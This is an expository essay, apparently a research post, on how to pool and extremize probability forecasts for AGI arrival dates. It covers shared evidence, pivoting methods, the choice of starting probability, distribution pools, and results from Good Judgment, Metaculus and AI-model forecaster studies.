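### Extreme compared with what

Lichtendahl and colleagues measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the starting probability. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days, so they consider a 40% forecast of rain more extreme than a 30% one, even though 40% is closer to 50%.

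This can reverse the direction of the correction. In another of the paper's examples, a new product has a starting probability of about 19% of making a profit in its first year, and each expert sees two data points about it. Suppose both experts say 36%. Under the paper's settings, the correct pooled forecast is 41% if all the data are private and 38% if the experts share one data point. Both forecasts are higher than 36%, so they are further from 19% and closer to 50%. Extremizing from 50% with d = 1.73 would instead lower the forecast to 27%, the risk already noted for early AGI dates.

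The paper also fitted a more flexible version of the model to two real data sets. One covered about 1.06 million home loans that Fannie Mae acquired in 2007, of which 8.5% ended in default. The other covered about 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. The "experts" were three machine-learning models trained on the same records. In each data set, the fitted pool was more extreme than the plain average in about 80% of cases and less extreme in the rest.

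The improvement in accuracy was small. On the loans, the fitted pool had a log score of 0.2327, compared with 0.2347 for the plain average and 0.2329 for a fitted log-odds pool. On the cars, the scores were 0.2925, 0.2966 and 0.2928. The fitted pool also weighted the three models unequally, with the most weight on the best one. Some of its less extreme forecasts may come from those weights, so the remaining 20% of cases isn't a reliable measure of how often shared evidence calls for anti-extremizing.

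### Moving away from the common view

For the experts who share a default, someone who had seen only the shared record would say 2/3. When the experts report 3/4 and 1/2, the average is 62.5% and the correct pool is 60%. When both report 3/4, the average is 75% and the correct pool is 80%. In both cases, the correct pool is on the same side of 2/3 as the average, but exactly 1.6 times as far away.

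A pooler who knew the shared evidence could therefore always extremize by the same factor, measuring from the forecast that evidence supports instead of from 50%. When the pooled forecast should be less extreme than the average, this adjustment moves the average away from the shared-evidence forecast and toward 50%.

Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, studied how to make this correction when the pooler doesn't know the common view. In the simplest version of their set-up, everyone sees the same shared sample of data and each person also sees a private sample. Each person's best estimate is a weighted combination:

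own estimate = (1 − w) × shared view + w × private evidence

Here w is the weight each person should give their private evidence, and 1 − w is the weight they should give the shared evidence, which includes anything everyone believed at the start. Averaging N people's estimates leaves the weight on the shared evidence at 1 − w, however large N is, and gives each private sample a weight of w/N. Someone who could see all the private samples in a large crowd could average them to get the truth, but the average estimate lies between the truth and the shared view.

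Giving some people more weight than others does not easily solve the problem. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that any weight on a person's forecast applies to both its shared and private parts. In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier proof that, in the worst case, no way of combining experts' forecasts beats following one expert picked at random, even under natural assumptions. They show that a pooler can do better by asking the experts for more than their forecasts.

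### Asking people what others will say

Palley and Soll ask one extra question. Each person gives her own estimate and then guesses the average of everybody else's.

Someone answering the extra question knows that the others have seen the shared sample, but she hasn't seen their private samples. Her best guess is that those samples will, on average, agree with her own estimate. She therefore expects the others' average to be

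guess about others = (1 − w) × shared view + w × own estimate

This puts her guess closer to the shared view than her own estimate is. The same holds for the averages across the crowd. Write f for the average estimate and g for the average guess about others. Then g lies between the shared view and f, so moving from f in the direction away from g also moves away from the shared view. For a large crowd, the right distance follows from the two equations:

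corrected estimate = f + (f − g) / w

Palley and Soll call this pivoting. It needs a value for w, which the pooler usually doesn't know. But w can't be more than 1, so the correction should be at least f − g. Their minimal pivot uses exactly that correction, giving 2f − g.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues for doubling the correction, which gives a forecast of 3f − 2g. He proves that, in a large crowd, 2(f − g) is the largest fixed multiple of f − g that can be added to the average without increasing its expected squared error, whatever w is and however many people have private evidence. The proof assumes that people answer both questions according to the model.

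### What happened in the experiments

In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, people estimated how often a biased coin lands heads. Everyone saw the results of a shared set of flips, and some or all of them saw extra flips. Palley and Soll also asked people to estimate grocery prices from pictures. Rilling compared the methods on these data by their root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. For the coins, the errors are in percentage points.

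| Task | Average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: everyone has their own private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins: only some people have their own private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Coins: some people have extra flips, the same ones for all of them | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

The minimal pivot cut the error by 29% when everyone had private flips. When the better-informed people had all seen the same extra flips, it did much less, and its improvement over the average wasn't statistically significant. Even perfectly separating the two sets of flips would then leave only one extra sample, whose errors a larger crowd can't average out. AGI forecasters who work at the same company could be in a similar position.

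Rilling also tested the methods on yes-or-no questions. Squaring his reported errors gives Brier scores of 0.190 for the average and 0.184 for the minimal pivot on round-of-16 games in an American college basketball tournament, and 0.188 and 0.186 on round-of-64 games. The gains on trivia were larger, with the score improving from 0.102 to 0.075 on the set of questions that people found easiest. Trivia suits the method because some people know the answer, whereas nobody knows the winner of a game beforehand. The modest basketball gains are therefore probably a better guide to what pivoting could do for AGI forecasts.

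In an additional analysis by Palley and Soll, the minimal pivot helped most when the coin's true chance of heads was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%, whereas ordinary extremizing should help most near 0% or 100%. Palley and Soll attribute the pivot's pattern to a lean toward 50% in both people's own estimates and their guesses about others' estimates, perhaps because many people came to the experiment believing that coins are fair. If everybody leans toward 50% for the same reason, their guesses about others lean that way too, and the pivot corrects only part of the error.

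### A shared trend chart for AGI

Suppose a large group of forecasters has seen the same chart of AI progress, and the chart alone supports a 70% chance of AGI by 2035. Each forecaster also has a private clue, such as how well AI systems handle the work in her field. Alone, the private clues would support 38% on average. Each forecaster gives the chart three quarters of the weight and her own clue one quarter, so the average forecast is 62%. When asked to predict the others' forecasts, they answer 68% on average, because they all know about the chart but can't see one another's clues.

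The gap is six points, so the minimal pivot lowers the pooled forecast to 56% and the neutral pivot lowers it to 50%. A pooler who knew that w was one quarter would lower it to 38%. Extremizing the average away from 50% with d = 1.73 raises it to 70%, which would be the right forecast if the chart were the only evidence. Anti-extremizing moves the average in the right direction but can't lower it below 50%.

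If the private clues supported 86% instead, the average forecast would be 74% and the average guess about others' forecasts would be 71%. The minimal pivot would then raise the pooled forecast to 77%, moving it in the same direction as extremizing. The chart and the share of weight everyone gives it are the same in both cases. The direction of the correction depends on whether the private clues support a higher or lower probability than the chart does.

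The full correction to 38% depends heavily on the private clues being independent and not biased as a group. If most of the forecasters work in software, their "private" clues largely repeat one another, and the pivot would move the pool away from one shared source and toward another. The model also treats each clue as a sample from a process with a fixed underlying rate. This assumption, which is natural for coin flips, is rather hard to apply to an event that happens once, although Palley and Soll list the forecast of a single event as a special case of their model.

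A forecasting platform using the method would have to ask the extra question before showing anyone the pooled forecast. Someone who has just seen a pooled forecast of 62% will guess 62%, leaving no gap between the guess and the pool to measure. A pooler who has studied the chart could instead estimate what forecast it supports and measure the gap from that estimate, but she would still need to judge how much weight the forecasters had given the chart.

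*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, by Powell, Satopää and colleagues, describes a method that uses only the forecasts. It treats a lopsided distribution of forecasts as a sign that a small minority disagrees strongly with everyone else. The formula shifts the pool's log-odds by an amount that depends on the lopsidedness, toward the minority if minorities were better informed on past questions and away from it if they were worse informed. There are no such past questions for AGI dates, so the pooler would have to borrow the size and direction of the shift from other subjects, where minorities may have disagreed for quite different reasons.

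## Extremizing a distribution over arrival dates, and the choice of starting probability

Each correction so far has dealt with one yes-or-no event, such as AGI by 2035. An arrival distribution gives a probability for every date. The obvious way to extremize it is to treat each date as a separate yes-or-no question and apply the same formula to each. The result depends heavily on the starting probability, which nobody can look up for AGI.

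### One formula applied to every date

Suppose a pool gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 80% by 2040. Extremizing from 50% with the all-purpose factor of d = 1.73 turns these into about 8%, 50% and 92%. The median stays at 2031, but the pooler now claims to know the date more precisely, putting 83% of the probability between 2028 and 2040 instead of 60%.

Measuring from 50% at every date is hard to justify. It assumes that, before seeing any evidence, everyone gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and also a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Anyone who believed both would have to think that AGI can't arrive between those dates.

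A more natural starting belief gives lower probabilities to nearer dates. The general formula, with everything in log-odds, is

extremized = start + d × (pool − start)

The two-headed coin shows why the formula needs the starting probability. Suppose the basket now holds nine fair coins and one two-headed coin, so the starting probability of drawing the two-headed coin is 10%. A forecaster who sees the drawn coin land heads once should raise that to 18% (odds of 2 to 9). If two forecasters watch separate flips of the coin and both see heads, the pooled probability should be 31% (odds of 4 to 9). The formula gives this answer with d = 2 and a start of 10%. With d = 2 and a start of 50%, it gives 5%, which is below the starting 10% even though both heads are evidence for the two-headed coin.

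Now suppose that the starting probabilities for AGI are 5% by 2028, 10% by 2031 and 20% by 2040. For 2028, the pool's log-odds are −1.386 and the starting log-odds are −2.944, a difference of 1.558. Multiplying the difference by 1.73 gives 2.695, and adding that to the starting log-odds gives −0.249, or a probability of 44%.

| | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 20% | 50% | 80% |
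| Extremized from 50% | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Extremized from 5%, 10% and 20% | 44% | 83% | 97% |

The median moves about two and a half years earlier, and the chance of AGI by 2028 is five times what it was with a starting probability of 50%. Both rows use the same forecasts and the same factor.

### Why the start can matter more than the factor

Rearranging the formula separates the two choices:

extremized = pool + (d − 1) × (pool − start)

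For any factor d above 1, the starting probability determines whether extremizing raises or lowers the pooled probability, and d affects only the size of the change. The next table shows the results for the pooled forecast of 20% by 2028 under several combinations of starting probability and d.

| Starting probability | d = 1.2 | d = 1.73 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 72% | 86% |
| 5% | 25% | 44% | 54% |
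| 10% | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 16% | 8% | 6% |

With a starting probability of 5%, the answer ranges from 25% to 54% depending on the factor. With a factor of 1.73, it ranges from 8% to 72% depending on the starting probability. Very low starting probabilities are especially troublesome because few people could defend 1% over 5% as their belief before any evidence, yet at this factor the two give answers 28 percentage points apart. The starting probability matters less as the factor approaches 1. With a factor of 1.1, starting probabilities of 50% and 1% give 18% and 26%, so a pooler who thinks that forecasters share nearly all their evidence doesn't need to choose the starting probability precisely.

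A theoretical result supports the same conclusion. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, compare pooling rules by how much of the possible improvement over the starting estimate each one guarantees, where the possible improvement is what someone who had seen all the experts' evidence would achieve. With five experts, and under their assumption of diminishing returns, plain averaging guarantees 34% of that improvement, extremizing from a known starting estimate guarantees 41%, and no rule that ignores that estimate can guarantee more than 36%.

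One of their proofs uses a simple case in which two experts each see one number and estimate the sum of the two. Each expert reports her own number plus the expected value of the other. Suppose both report 12. If each number has an expected value of 5, the starting estimate of the sum is 10, but each expert saw a 7, so the sum is 14. If the expected value is 7, the starting estimate is 14, but each expert saw a 5, so the sum is 10. The pooler has to move up from 12 in the first case and down in the second, and she can't tell from the reports alone which case she is in.

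### What could serve as a start for AGI

Lichtendahl and colleagues criticise earlier methods for fixing the starting probability at one half or leaving it out. Forecasts about weather and loans can use known base rates instead, but for AGI it isn't obvious what "starting probability" refers to. Neyman raised much the same doubt about pooled probabilities in general when he read a draft of *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*. A commenter on the post answered that a historical baseline "may be somewhat arbitrary and unreliable, but so is 1:1 odds".

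One candidate for the starting probability is a base rate for technologies. Researchers have been trying to build thinking machines since about 1956, so they have gone about 70 years without AGI. If each year counts as one record, like a borrower in the loan example, and every yearly chance of success was equally likely at the outset, the chance of success within the next m years after n years of failure is m/(n + m + 1). With n = 70, the starting probabilities are 3% by 2028, 7% by 2031 and 16% by 2040.

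The starting probabilities depend on which years one chooses to count. Spending and computing power were tiny for most of the 70 years, so one could reasonably begin in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. The starting probabilities then rise to 12%, 25% and 48%.

| Years counted since | Start by 2028 | Extremized, by 2028 | Extremized, by 2031 | Extremized, by 2040 |
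|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 3% | 55% | 87% | 97% |
| 2012 | 12% | 28% | 69% | 92% |

Both counts use the same pool and the same extremizing factor, but one gives almost twice the probability for 2028 that the other does. Counting other technologies instead of years raises a similar problem, since the rate depends on which inventions go on the list. Sevilla got better scores on resolved Metaculus questions by starting from the share that had resolved yes, but that share covers questions of all kinds, so it is of little use for AGI.

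The reader who defended historical baselines proposed using an earlier pool on the same question as the starting probability. In October 2022 the Metaculus pool gave a 29% chance of AGI by 2030, and the median is now November 2030. If both refer to the same event, the pool for 2030 has risen to about 50%, and extremizing from 29% with d = 1.73 raises it further, to 66%. An advantage of this starting probability is that forecasters actually believed it. But the formula then treats whatever changed their minds as partly private, and much of the news since 2022 was public. If everyone moved from 29% to 50% after seeing the same model releases, the pool already fully reflects those releases, and extremizing the change would count them again. Extremizing might still help if forecasters tend to update too slowly, but it would then be correcting a shared error, which would need its own evidence.

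The same reader suggested recruiting two groups with calibration training, one of specialists and one of people who know little about the subject, and telling the second group not to do much research. The second group's pooled forecast would supply the starting probability for extremizing the first group's. An organisation could do this now, but people who have used a chatbot or read the news have already seen some of the specialists' evidence, and calibration on short-range questions doesn't establish calibration on AGI. The bigger problem is that specialists have far more evidence in common than the public does. If the starting probability comes from the public, the effect of all that shared evidence is included in the difference between the starting probability and the specialists' pooled forecast, which the formula magnifies.

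In the loan example, the start that worked for every pair of reports was the forecast that the shared evidence alone supported. The equivalent for AGI is the forecast of someone who had read everything the forecasters have in common and nothing else. Suppose such a reader would say 18% by 2028, 45% by 2031 and 76% by 2040. Extremizing the pool from there with d = 1.73 gives 22%, 54% and 83%, which is close to the pool itself. So a pooler who believes that AGI forecasters share most of their evidence can consistently use either a distant start with a factor near 1 or a start near the pool with a larger factor that reflects only private evidence. Combining a distant start with the larger factor produces the 44% for 2028, which would need a good deal of private evidence to justify.

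The objection to this starting probability is that the pooler would have to estimate it herself, and any error in her estimate would enter the result multiplied by d − 1.

### When the extremized curve goes down

The probability that AGI has arrived by some date can't fall as the date moves later. Extremizing preserves this property if every date has the same starting probability, because a higher pooled probability then always gives a higher result. If the starting probability rises with the date, the extremized probability can fall, because the starting log-odds enter the formula with a minus sign. It falls whenever the log-odds of the starting probability rise more than d/(d − 1) times as much as those of the pooled probability. For d = 1.73, that limit is 2.37.

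The starts of 5%, 10% and 20% stay well within the limit, but the problem appears at later dates. Many AGI forecasts level off late in the century because forecasters leave some chance that AGI never comes. If the pool rises from 80% by 2040 to only 85% by 2100, while the start based on 70 years of failure rises from 16% to 51%, the extremized probability falls from 97% to 95%. This implies a chance of about minus 2% that AGI arrives between those dates, which is incoherent. With this start, the pool would need to reach at least 89% by 2100 to keep the extremized probability from falling.

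A pooler can avoid negative probabilities by extremizing the probability of each period instead of each cumulative figure. For each period, the pooler raises the pooled probability to the power d and divides it by the starting probability raised to the power d − 1, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Sevilla suggests in a footnote that extremizing may extend to the logarithm of a probability density, which is the continuous version of this idea.

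| | Up to 2028 | 2028 to 2031 | 2031 to 2040 | After 2040 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% | 10% | 80% |
| Pool | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Extremized with d = 1.73 | 23% | 46% | 28% | 3% |

These add up to 23% by 2028, 69% by 2031 and 97% by 2040. The date-by-date formula gave 44%, 83% and 97% from the same inputs. The results differ because the date-by-date formula compares "by 2028" with all later dates combined. The pooled probability for the period from 2028 to 2031 is six times its starting value, the largest increase of any period, so extremizing by period moves probability there. This method is coherent, but its answer changes with the choice of periods. With only two periods, before and after 2028, it would also give 44% by 2028.

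### Forecasts of a single year

Some forecasters name a year and give no probabilities. Extremizing a year seems to make no sense at first, because years have no equivalent of 0% and 100% to move toward. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, solve this by defining extremizing as a move away from the least informed forecast, which is the average outcome one would expect beforehand. Their rule is

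pooled value = prior mean + α × (average forecast − prior mean)

where α plays the part of d. They prove that Ranjan and Gneiting's result about overcautious averages holds for quantities as well as probabilities.

They also fitted α to simulated data with different amounts of overlap, in which five forecasters each used between 12% and 20% of the available information. When no two forecasters shared any information, the best α was 5.01. When all five shared the same 12%, it was 1.30, and extremizing only reduced the average squared error from 0.789 to 0.776, while the best possible pool scored 0.684. The best pool subtracts the shared evidence that the average counts repeatedly, which no single factor can do.

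The pattern was similar for a practical problem, predicting the strength of concrete from eight measurements. Two statistical models that each used four measurements, with none in common, needed an α of 1.70, and extremizing lowered the squared error by 15%. When the models had two of their four measurements in common, α was 1.44 and the error fell by 4%.

Applied to AGI dates, the rule can give a date that has already passed. Suppose the forecasts average 2035 and the prior mean is 2060. With α = 1.30 the pooled date is mid-2027, but with α = 1.73 it is 2017, because a straight-line rule doesn't rule out past dates. One fix is to extremize the logarithm of the waiting time. Counting from 2026, the forecasts average 9 years and the prior is 34 years, so a factor of 1.73 gives about 3.4 years, or 2029. That date is possible, but the large difference between the two results shows how much the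 pooled date depends on the scale.

The theory also requires each forecast to be a mean, but people who name a year for AGI usually intend a median or a most likely date. Because arrival distributions have long late tails, the mean can be decades later than the median. The mean doesn't exist for a forecaster who thinks AGI may never arrive.

### A pool built for whole distributions

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) had shown in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, well before Krüger, that averages of whole distributions are too wide. They looked at where outcomes fall within the forecasts. If a forecaster's distributions are calibrated, outcomes land below her 10th percentile 10% of the time, below her 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. If you average several different calibrated distributions, outcomes land too often near the middle of the averaged distribution.

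Their remedy, the beta-transformed pool, averages the forecasters' probabilities at each date and passes the result through a fixed curve:

pooled probability by date t = B( weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities by date t )

B is the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β (this α is unrelated to the factor for years). When both are 1, the curve changes nothing. When they are equal and above 1, it pushes probabilities away from 50%, much as d does. Unequal values also move the median, so the two parameters together serve as both an extremizing factor and a starting probability. Because the same rising curve applies at every date, the adjusted probability never falls from one date to a later one.

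Gneiting and Ranjan tried it on three sets of forecasts. In a simulation, three forecasters each had some public evidence and a roughly equal amount of private evidence, and the best parameters were 1.49 and 1.44. For two-day temperature forecasts in Seattle from eight weather models, both parameters were 1.47. For daily stock returns they were 1.10 and 1.08, and the log score was only 0.001 better than with plain averaging.

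These corrections are mild. Applied to the illustrative AGI pool, the Seattle parameters change 20%, 50% and 80% to about 15%, 50% and 85%, compared with 8%, 50% and 92% using d = 1.73. The stock-market parameters would move each figure by less than two points.

Gneiting and Ranjan estimated the parameters from 500 past cases in the simulation and in Seattle, and from more than 4,000 for stocks. They say that the plain average may be the best choice when past cases are scarce. It can also suit overconfident experts, they add, because averaging widens distributions that are too narrow. A later, more flexible version, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015), mixes several beta curves and has even more parameters to estimate.

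In the test closest to forecasting an AGI date, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) pooled two forecasts of when the first hard freeze of the autumn would come (*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*). In their simulations with 1,000 past cases, the beta-transformed pool and a similar one based on normal scores were well calibrated, while the plain weighted average was too wide. With 20 past cases, the two flexible pools became too narrow.

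They then used real forecasts for 103 places in and around Norway, with 19 past years for fitting. After they corrected each forecast for known biases, the weighted average did best, with an error of 0.0723 on a version of the Brier score that covers all dates. The beta-transformed pool scored 0.0760, worse than the better of the two forecasts on its own (0.0748). On the uncorrected forecasts, the beta-transformed pool did better than the weighted average (0.0745 against 0.0837), because its extra parameters could remove some of the bias. AGI forecasts may well be biased too, but there are no past arrivals to fit the parameters to, so a pooler would have to guess the size and direction of the correction.

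## What resolved questions show about how much to extremize

Researchers can fit extremizing factors to thousands of resolved questions about politics, economics and other subjects. Many come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the tournament from 2011 and posed 100 to 150 questions a year. One question was whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali before 10 April 2013.

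### Fitted factors from the Good Judgment Project

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts from more than 1,300 of these volunteers on 69 questions. They multiplied the log-odds average by a single factor, the one that best fitted the outcomes. The extremized log-odds average had a better Brier score than the plain averages and the more complicated rules they tried.

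The data did not settle how large the extremizing factor should be. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla reports a range of 1.161 to 3.921. The lowest factor moves a pooled forecast of 70% to 73%, and the highest moves it to 97%. He also worries that a factor chosen after the outcomes are known may overfit those questions.

A larger study of the same tournament, *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), partly addresses that worry. It covers more than 2,300 forecasters and 166 events over two years, and its model accounts for forecasters' self-rated expertise. The model's pooled probabilities were well calibrated on both the data used to fit it and held-out data. But the held-out data came from the same tournament, with the same kinds of forecasters and questions.

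A better score also doesn't show why extremizing helped. Pooling rules can improve tournament forecasts by reducing bias, reducing random noise, or extracting more information from the group (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022). Only the last concerns information overlap. An extremizing factor fitted to outcomes corrects for whatever was wrong with the pool, including errors that everyone shared.

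### A small gain for 44 superforecasters

One test did use a rule derived from overlap. In their paper on the partial-information model, Satopää and colleagues pooled the forecasts of 44 superforecasters on 123 events, of which 23 occurred. The project had picked these forecasters from the top 1% in the tournament's first year, and the test used their forecasts from the second. Each event had between 17 and 34 forecasts. The rule estimated each forecaster's share of the information and the overlap for each event from that event's forecasts alone, without using any outcomes.

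| Pooling rule | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Log-odds average | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Average of normal scores | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Partial-information rule | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

Calibration error is the squared gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened. Resolution is higher when the pool separates likely events from unlikely ones. Apart from rounding, the Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution plus 0.152, the score for forecasting 19% (23 out of 123) every time.

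Switching from the mean to the log-odds average improved the score by 0.004, and extremizing improved it by another 0.005. Most of the second gain came from better calibration, as one would expect if the log-odds average was too cautious.

The gain is fragile, though. It totals about 0.6 Brier points over 123 events. Raising a forecast from 80% to 90% improves the score by 0.03 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.17 if it doesn't, so three such events turning out the other way would have erased nearly all of the gain. The rule pushes pooled forecasts away from 50%, so it lowers all those under 50%, and four fifths of the events didn't happen. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the low base rate rather than from combining private evidence. Satopää and colleagues present the test as a simple demonstration, not a thorough evaluation.

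### Why teams of superforecasters need less

The same paper says that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. This can plausibly be reconciled with the test, which pooled superforecasters from the whole elite group rather than from a single team. Teammates discuss the questions and can share what they find, while people on different teams may have read quite different things. Information should therefore overlap less across the whole group than within a team, and a gain of 0.005 is about what mild extremizing might bring. Nobody tested this explanation directly.

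Their own explanation is that superforecasters know a great deal and work together, so each forecast already uses nearly all the group's information. Working together matters much more than knowing a great deal. In the symmetric model with 24 forecasters and an overlap fixed at 0.9, the extremizing factor rises from 1.11 to 1.21 as the share of the information pool each forecaster uses rises from a tenth to six tenths. The factor falls to 1.02 only when the overlap reaches about 0.99.

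In the Good Judgment data, the more expert people considered themselves, the less extremizing their pooled forecast needed. Satopää and colleagues had predicted from their model that extremizing should increase with subject-matter expertise. This result fits their model only if experts also share more of their information, which is how they interpret it. Baron and colleagues found the same pattern and attributed it to experts missing less evidence. On either explanation, a group of AGI specialists should need a smaller extremizing factor than a group of casual forecasters.

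However, the fitted factors may be too low for forecasters who simply report their beliefs. The project published the names and Brier scores of its top 20 forecasters, and someone who wants to reach the top of such a list can do better by forecasting more boldly than she believes. If many people did so, their forecasts needed less extremizing than their actual beliefs would have.

### A factor for the worst case

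Fitting an extremizing factor to past questions assumes that the next group of forecasters will resemble the last one. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which approaches √3 (about 1.73) in large groups, avoids that assumption. It guarantees the pooler the largest share of the possible improvement over the starting estimate, even if an opponent who knows her rule arranges the experts' evidence to make it perform badly.

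No pooling rule can guarantee an accurate forecast if an opponent can choose any evidence for the experts to see. Suppose each of two experts sees a private coin flip, and the event is that the two coins differ. Each expert says 50% whatever she sees, so the pooler can't learn the answer from their reports, even though the experts together know it.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore require diminishing returns, meaning that one more expert's evidence must improve the estimate less when the pooler already has more of the other experts' evidence. They call their exact version "projective substitutes". The coin example breaks this condition because the second flip is worthless alone but decisive once the first is known. AGI evidence might sometimes break it too. If one forecaster knows how much computing power AGI needs and another knows how much will be available, each figure may be of little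 use without the other.

Even with the condition in place, a single factor has to be a compromise. Suppose five experts each see a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the pooler can't tell which of two arrangements holds:

- The five numbers are separate, and the experts are estimating their sum. Each reports her own number, since she expects the others to be zero. The average is a fifth of the sum, so the right factor is 5.
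- All five see the same number, and that number is what they are estimating. The average is already correct, so the right factor is 1.

Extremizing by a factor of d gives an error, as a fraction of the true value, of 1 − d/5 if the numbers are separate and d − 1 if they are the same. These errors are equal at d = 5/3, where both are two thirds. The squared error is then 4/9 of the original, so the pooler gets 5/9 (56%) of the possible improvement in either case, compared with all of it if she had known which case held.

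The opponent in the full theorem can choose harder arrangements than these, which is why the guarantee for five experts is only 41%. A pooler who knows which arrangement she faces does worse if she hedges against all of them. For example, if everybody saw the same number, extremizing by 1.73 recovers 47% of the possible improvement, while leaving the average alone recovers 100%.

The guarantee also shrinks quickly as the group grows. For k experts it is roughly 2.6/k, compared with 1.87/k for the plain average and 1/k for following one expert picked at random. With 100 forecasters, extremizing by the recommended factor is guaranteed less than 3% of the possible improvement, and plain averaging less than 2%. A pool will usually do far better than its guarantee, but the guarantee is the theorem's only support for 1.73, and it is almost zero for a crowd the size of Metaculus.

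### The test on Metaculus

Sevilla tested the factor on real forecasts by scoring several rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions. He ran most of the rules twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on recent forecasts. The table gives log scores, where lower is better.

| Pooling rule | Equal weights | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.439 | 0.392 |
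| Median | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Log-odds average | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| Extremized from 50%, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.393 | 0.351 |
| Extremized from 50%, best factor in hindsight | 0.391 | 0.350 |
| Extremized from 36%, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.377 | 0.340 |

Extremizing away from 50% improved the recency-weighted log-odds average's score from 0.370 to 0.351 (lower is better). The factor from the theorem did almost as well as 1.55, the best factor Sevilla found in hindsight, so the exact value hardly mattered in this range. Metaculus's own extremized prediction, available for 774 of the questions, scored 0.361.

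Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the log-odds average by 0.040, about twice the 0.019 gained from extremizing. Published AGI forecasts can be years old, so an organisation might gain more by discarding stale ones than by choosing an extremizing factor.

These results are also some evidence against relying too heavily on overlap in forecasters' evidence when deciding how much to extremize. Metaculus users discuss questions in public comments and can see the pooled forecast, so they must share a good deal of information, yet their pool needed an extremizing factor of about 1.5. Either they had more private evidence than one would guess, or the factor corrected for something else, such as a habit of caution.

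The best score, 0.340, came from a starting probability of 36%, the share of the questions that had resolved yes. Nobody could have known that share in advance, and Sevilla calls using it "in a sense cheating". He checked how much the share had moved over time and took the result as weak evidence that it was stable. With a factor of 1.73, starting from 36% is the same as extremizing from 50% and then adding 0.42 to the log-odds on every question, which turns a pool of 50% into 60%. The improvement could therefore mean that 36% was the forecasters' common starting point or, equally, that the crowd's forecasts were generally too low, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

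After reading a draft, Neyman also questioned the theorem's target, which is to maximise a guaranteed share of the possible improvement in squared error. He would rather minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the pool and the true odds, which is the expected extra log score from using the pool instead of the right probability. That target could give a different factor. He suspected, too, that a rule could do better by extremizing less when forecasts are close together. Sevilla himself recommends the factor only tentatively.

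### Pools of AI forecasters

Overlap in evidence is hard to measure among human forecasters, who rarely record what they have read. AI systems are easier to study because researchers can give them the same questions and search results and run them many times.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compared five language models on 113 Metaculus questions that resolved between May and July 2025. They collected the research for each question beforehand and put it in a fixed prompt. GPT-5's and Kimi K2.5's forecasts closely tracked Gemini 3 Pro's. Forecasts from Grok 4 and an open-weight model that the researchers had trained on forecasting questions differed more.

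The researchers then tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination was two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, the best combination without Grok 4 scored 1.7 points lower, even though Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. The researchers chose the best combination on the same 113 questions and computed no confidence intervals, so they trust the ranking more than the sizes of the differences.

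Although the study doesn't test extremizing, it shows that forecasters developed by different companies can be near duplicates, and that the number of forecasters in a pool overstates how much information the pool contains.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring an extremizing factor. The study pooled 70 AI forecasters in pairs on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. One of its pooling rules multiplies each model's log-odds by that model's own weight and adds the results. The weights were learned from half of the questions and scored on the other half. They don't have to add up to 1, so their sum acts as an extremizing factor. When both models forecast 70%, a sum above 1 raises the pooled forecast and a sum below 1 moves it back toward 50%.

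Peng and colleagues divided the models into groups that had answered the same questions. In the 16 groups with at least 1,000 questions in common, the weights of the best-scoring pair summed to between 0.76 and 1.58, with a median of about 1.01. In the nine groups with at least 4,000 questions in common, which consist mostly of older models, the sums were between 0.65 and 0.85. So the typical pair needed no extremizing, and many pairs needed their pooled forecast moved toward 50% instead.

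Overlap alone can't bring the factor below 1, so many of the individual models were probably overconfident. Results from another rule suggest that the models also shared an error. This rule adds the probabilities themselves after multiplying each by a learned weight. In one group, the best pair's weights were 0.45 and 0.23, so two forecasts of 70% became a pooled forecast of 48%. That pair had a Brier score of 0.152, compared with 0.173 for the best pair under the log-odds rule and 0.180 for the strongest single model. The models apparently gave "yes" too high a probability, and extremizing away from 50% would have made their high forecasts worse.

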